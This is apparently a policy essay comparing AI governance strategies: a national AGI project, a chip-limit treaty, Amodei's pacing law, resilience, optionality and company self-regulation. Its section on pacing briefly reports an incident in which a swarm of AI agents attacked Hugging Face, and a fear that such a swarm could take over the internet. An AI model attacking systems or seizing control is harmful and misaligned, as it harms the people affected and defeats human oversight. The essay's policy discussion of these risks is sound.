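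If the plan went well, one secure project with a long lead would have time to stop and fix problems. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, fewer competitors usually means less danger. But the project would remove only the American competitors, and it might prompt China to speed up its own work.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it is wise. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed any of a list of dangerous abilities. Staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. A board of technical experts would have legal authority from Congress to refuse permission to train the next model.

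Governments can learn to pass warnings upward quickly. An American system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, cut the time reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour within a year. Stopping a large project is harder. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project to get the bomb before Germany did. By the end of 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left on moral grounds. An AI project founded to beat China would be similarly hard to stop, and a president in a hurry could try to bypass the board.

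In 2024, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought examined whether Western countries should have just one AGI project. They found it unclear how a single project would affect the race with China or security against theft, and tentatively concluded that it would be worse because it would concentrate power.

The plan requires foresight, capacity and restraint from the state. Without foresight, officials might race against a rival that is far behind, as they did over the imaginary missile gap. Without the capacity to hire and keep the best researchers, the government would shut down the companies and replace them with something worse. Without restraint, a few officials would control the most powerful AI in the country, with no competitor able to expose or resist a coup.

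### An international halt

In November 2025 four MIRI researchers published a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop the development of superintelligence. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers think GPT-4 required in 2022. Anyone whose chips had more computing power in total than 16 H100s, an advanced Nvidia model, would have to keep them in a facility that inspectors could monitor.

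These limits work together. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. A hidden cluster of 16 chips would then need

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the training limit. A cheater would need many more chips, which inspectors would have a better chance of finding.

Better methods could undermine the limit. If the computing needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after three years a training run at the limit could match one that needs 27 times as much computing today. The draft therefore also bans some research, though research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips. The MIRI researchers thought the treaty would be sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

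At its best, a halt would give researchers years to learn how to control superintelligence, with no rival gaining from the delay. Governments would have to agree on the danger before a disaster proved it. They would also have to trace chips across many countries, refrain from running secret projects, and avoid bombing a data center on weak evidence of cheating. Without foresight, states would sign too late. Honest states would fall behind cheaters if inspections were poor, a fear that helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

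A national ban would be simpler but would bind only one country's companies. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed to outlaw superintelligence permanently in the United States. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), a summary of their bill defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". A company may not know whether a model meets that definition until after training, so enforcers would need a measure they could apply beforehand, such as the amount of computing.

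In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei rejects a halt, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause by one side, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. A treaty with good inspections would largely address Amodei's concern about rivals, but would not resolve the disagreement about benefits and safety.

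The US and Chinese governments are still far from such a treaty. In September 2026 the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis, but it would not limit anyone's research.

### Binding rules and a slower pace

Other people want AI development to continue more slowly, under binding rules. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that work.

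*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, pointed out that the letter's signers wanted the means to slow down later and did not have to agree that the time had come. Many people misread the request, including ARY News, whose *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026) described it as a call for government help in slowing the release of advanced models. Sam Altman did not sign, but he said that day that companies might have to pace development. He wanted a way to do it that felt like neither regulatory capture nor collusion among the companies.

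Amodei, who did sign, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should slow down at once. One of his reasons was an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behavior, but he argued that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk.

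On November 30 he outlined a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed private testers would check models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a model's training, internal use or release.
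- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors do at some banks.
- A much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build later ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
- An agency such as CAISSI would set thresholds of ability that models could not pass without matching improvements in safety.

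The wait matters most if AI begins to improve itself very quickly. Suppose a company needs 120 days to build its next model, and each model halves the time needed for the one after it. The models would take 120, 60, 30 and 15 days, and so on, so the whole series would fit into 240 days if nothing else slowed it. If each model had to wait 60 days before working on its successor, the company could build at most about six generations a year. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), would allow up to 26 generations a year.

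A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much more capable", so regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last model that was subject to the wait. They would also need to see models that the company used only internally, which is why the evaluators inside the company matter.

The plan depends on an agency being able to judge how much safety is enough for abilities that no model yet has, and Amodei suggests no numbers for the thresholds. An agency that judged badly would stop harmless models and approve dangerous ones. The plan also requires capacity that the United States lacks, since Congress gives CAISSI about $10 million a year. With too few experts, officials would have to believe what the companies told them. Finally, officials who can block a company's training must use that power only for safety. Otherwise they could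 reward friendly companies and punish critics, which the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models make easy to imagine.

### The charge of regulatory capture

VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Sacks argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but the many small companies with custom models cannot. His general point is sound. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 20 percent for one with sales of $100 million.

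But Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, so most of the small models Sacks mentioned would be exempt. New companies trying to reach the frontier would bear the cost, which Congress could reduce by paying for the tests. A blanket exemption for small companies would be riskier, because some small models are dangerous, especially if anyone can download them and remove the safeguards.

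President Trump asked in September when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. DuPont came close when it backed limits on its own CFCs. Those limits were a good idea even though the company hoped to profit from them. Amodei's commercial interest is a reason to check his proposal carefully, but it likewise does not show that the proposal is wrong. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race when Amodei called for a slower one, and objects to letting the industry regulate itself. That objection is a reason to keep companies from setting the thresholds, which would require a stronger public agency.

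Mowshowitz worries instead that the rules would be too easy to satisfy. He says Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law but actually follows a separate policy. A company that wanted to mislead regulators could presumably do worse.

The Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July, would grant some of the powers Amodei wants. Under it, the commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The word "imminent" protects companies from orders based on speculation, but it could also prevent action until very late. Another bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut their systems down. Congress had passed neither bill by early December.

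### Resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think governments should put most of their effort into making society more resilient to harm. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that keeping dangerous AI in few hands would delay its spread by a few months at most, because competitors soon match the best models and anyone can download some of the competing models. A breakthrough that made training cheap could eliminate even that delay.

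Their model is computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. For a time, 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline, but defenders gained the advantage because they used the tools too and had better access to their own systems. Following this model for AI, governments would help schools, hospitals and power grids find and fix their weaknesses. To guard against biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker uses AI.

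Kapoor and Narayanan call a government intervention extraordinary to the degree that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, and bypasses the normal process of lawmaking. The June 2026 order against Anthropic did all three. Amodei's proposal would go through Congress, so it would not bypass lawmaking. It also partly avoids the problem of restricting people who are not responsible, because a developer that loses control of its own model is directly responsible for the resulting harm. Kapoor and Narayanan's case is therefore stronger against controls on misuse than against rules meant to keep developers in control of their systems.

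Resilience requires less foresight than the other public strategies, because a well-defended hospital is safer whoever attacks it. It also gives officials little new power to abuse. But it takes a lot of ordinary competence, because Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of local organizations have to act on warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the United States is bad at this, and that this weakness makes emergency orders tempting because a president can issue one alone. Writing when the June executive order was still a rumor, they warned that governments that neglected resilience would be forced into harsher and less effective measures.

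In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, in which they call AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. The three still expect human institutions to determine how quickly AI's effects are felt, and they call for institutional reform as well as resilience. Reform is harder to achieve. Voters seldom reward preparedness, and the federal cybersecurity agency has lost almost a third of its staff.

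If governments never build the capacity that resilience requires, attackers will adopt new models faster than small hospitals can fix their software. Even a capable government could not recover from some disasters, such as permanently losing control of a superintelligent system. A short delay before a model's release can make resilience work better, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing could give defenders time to prepare.

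### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock want governments to prepare to regulate without yet restricting what companies build. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that nobody can predict its form, that some public oversight will eventually be necessary, and that building the capacity for it takes years. They therefore argue that governments should spend almost without limit on gathering information and hiring experts, and choose their rules when they know more.

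Most of their measures cost companies little. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have emailed the government every few months. Other measures would protect employees who reported dangers even when no one had broken a law, improve security against theft, and create a reserve of private experts for the government to call on in an emergency. Agencies would define frontier models, because legislatures take too long to correct a mistake. For example, a California bill vetoed in 2024 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the model on which it built one of the world's best.

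Winter and Bullock argue that a 5 percent chance of helping would justify the spending a thousand times over. That depends on how much a program would help. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a program has a 5 percent chance of cutting its probability by a tenth of a percentage point. The program's expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.001 × $100 trillion = $5 billion, which would easily justify CAISSI's budget but not spending $10 billion. Governments would still have to choose among programs, especially since the programs would compete for the same few experts.

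The strategy assumes that officials will recognize the moment to act and then act quickly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. A government could collect excellent reports and still be debating them when the danger arrived. Winter and Bullock suggest passing rules in advance that take effect only when a model crosses a stated threshold. This could reduce the risk of delay, but somebody would have to choose the threshold early.

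A more serious objection is that a government might abuse powers meant for later use. Winter and Bullock reply that the ability to test models or receive reports gives officials little to abuse. They left out wider emergency powers because the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed that a government could use them to punish a company.

The events of 2026 mostly support them. The administration acted against Anthropic in March and June under existing laws, so the lack of AI-specific powers did not protect the company. Lack of preparation may have made the June order worse, since officials had no settled procedure for checking a warning. However, a government can still use information against a company, since a president who knew every weakness in its unreleased models would have more leverage in a contract dispute with it.

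Their proposed remedy for overzealous regulators is also weaker than it looks. They rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but in June senior officials applied the pressure and the president approved the order, and the White House cannot act as a check on itself. The strategy is safest if reports go to a technical agency with legal limits on how it can share them, and if any power to stop a model has its own checks.

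### Plans that expect little from the state

Some people have concluded that governments will be too slow, so they rely on AI companies and their staff instead. Amodei calls Anthropic's version a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become more interested in the practice. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators in and postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

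This approach can start immediately, and it uses the people who know the models best. It may also be the only one available when politicians lose interest. Whittlestone suggests using such periods to pursue policies that also serve other goals, such as faster vaccine development, and to draft stronger rules for when an incident revives concern.

The weakness of voluntary restraint is that a company can change its mind. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that Anthropic has committed at least $518 billion to computing over a decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of it, so it would owe more than $400 billion even if its researchers wanted to stop. VandeHei and Allen relay a report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees now consider their companies' strongest internal models unsafe to release, but those employees cannot make a competitor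 delay its own release.

Private auditors help only if they have enough access and someone is required to respond to their findings. Mowshowitz says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's arrangement will provide meaningful oversight. Nossel (2026), in *Tying Tech to the Mast*, draws lessons from serving on Meta's Oversight Board. The board can overturn Meta's decisions about individual posts, but Meta can reject its advice on policy. A company could likewise reject the advice of an AI auditor that had only the power to advise, even when that advice mattered most.

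Even these plans need something from the state. Companies that agree to slow down together may violate antitrust law, so Amodei wants government support for some kinds of coordination. Winter and Bullock point out that the leading proposals for private regulation depend on a competent public office to license the private regulators. Officials must also not punish a company for being cautious. If officials lack foresight, companies have to act without their help. If they lack capacity, nobody can force the least careful company to follow the others. If they lack restraint, they may seize the technology or pressure a company to remove the limits it has set.

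### The demands compared

| Strategy | Foresight | Capacity | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-run project | Very high: judge rivals' progress and whether AI can be made safe | Very high: build the best AI and protect it | Very high: give up sole control or stop when ahead |
| International halt | High: agree on the danger before a disaster | Very high: track chips and research worldwide | High: neither cheat nor attack on weak evidence |
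| Binding rules and slower pace | High: set thresholds for future models | High: test models and enforce decisions | High: block models only for safety |
| Resilience | Low to moderate: find common weaknesses | High: coordinate thousands of organizations | Low: avoid falling back on emergency controls |
| Radical optionality | Moderate: recognize when to act | Moderate now, high later | Moderate now, high later |
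| Relying on companies | Low | Low: permit coordination and license auditors | Moderate: leave cautious companies alone |

A strategy can require little of government and still be unsafe. Relying on companies requires the least of officials because it gives them little power to stop a reckless developer. Resilience and the information-gathering part of radical optionality seem best for a government that may not restrain itself. A government could start both now, and they would still be useful if it later chose binding rules or a treaty.

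### Safeguards that cost little capacity

Stricter strategies become less dangerous if the law limits how officials use their powers. Some limits would severely weaken an emergency response. If officials needed permission from a court or consent from several independent bodies before acting, they might act too late. Other limits take effect after the government has acted, or improve its decision.

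Independent testers are the best of these because they add capacity as well as restraint. They can tell officials whether a warning is sound and give a company evidence to challenge a mistaken order. Testers need protection from both the government and the companies they examine. The head of a testing institute could serve a fixed term, making it harder for a president to remove a director after four days, as the White House did at CAISI. Public funding would keep testers from depending on the companies for money.

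Publishing criteria also has little downside, since the test questions can stay secret. The criteria would cover what kinds of danger justify an order, who decides, and what a company must do to have the order lifted. Companies could then prepare, and outsiders could see whether officials had treated two similar models differently. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) presents the June 2026 order as further evidence that the country needs a more stable system.

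Sunset clauses, which end a power or an order on a set date, work best for individual orders. An expiry date on the testing institute itself would drive away staff. An AI order should lapse unless somebody other than the official who issued it agrees to renew it. American presidents, by contrast, can extend national emergencies on their own authority, and they have renewed one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades.

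Judicial review causes almost no delay if the order stays in force while the judge considers it. But the review itself is slow, and judges often defer to the government on national security, particularly when the evidence is secret. A report from independent testers would give judges evidence that doesn't come from the government.

Together, these safeguards could have worked well in June 2026. Suppose the law had allowed the commerce secretary to suspend a model for seven days after finding in writing that it met published criteria. The government would have stopped a dangerous model just as quickly, and testers would have spent the week checking Amazon's report. If they had found no serious danger, the order would have expired on the seventh day instead of lasting 18 days.

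None of this would restrain a government that had replaced its officials with obedient AI. For that case, Winter and Bullock propose that governments use only AI systems that follow the law. Testers would measure how reliably each system refuses an illegal order, and legislators would forbid officials to use any that failed. Governments would lose very little useful capacity, since no lawful task requires an AI system that will break the law.
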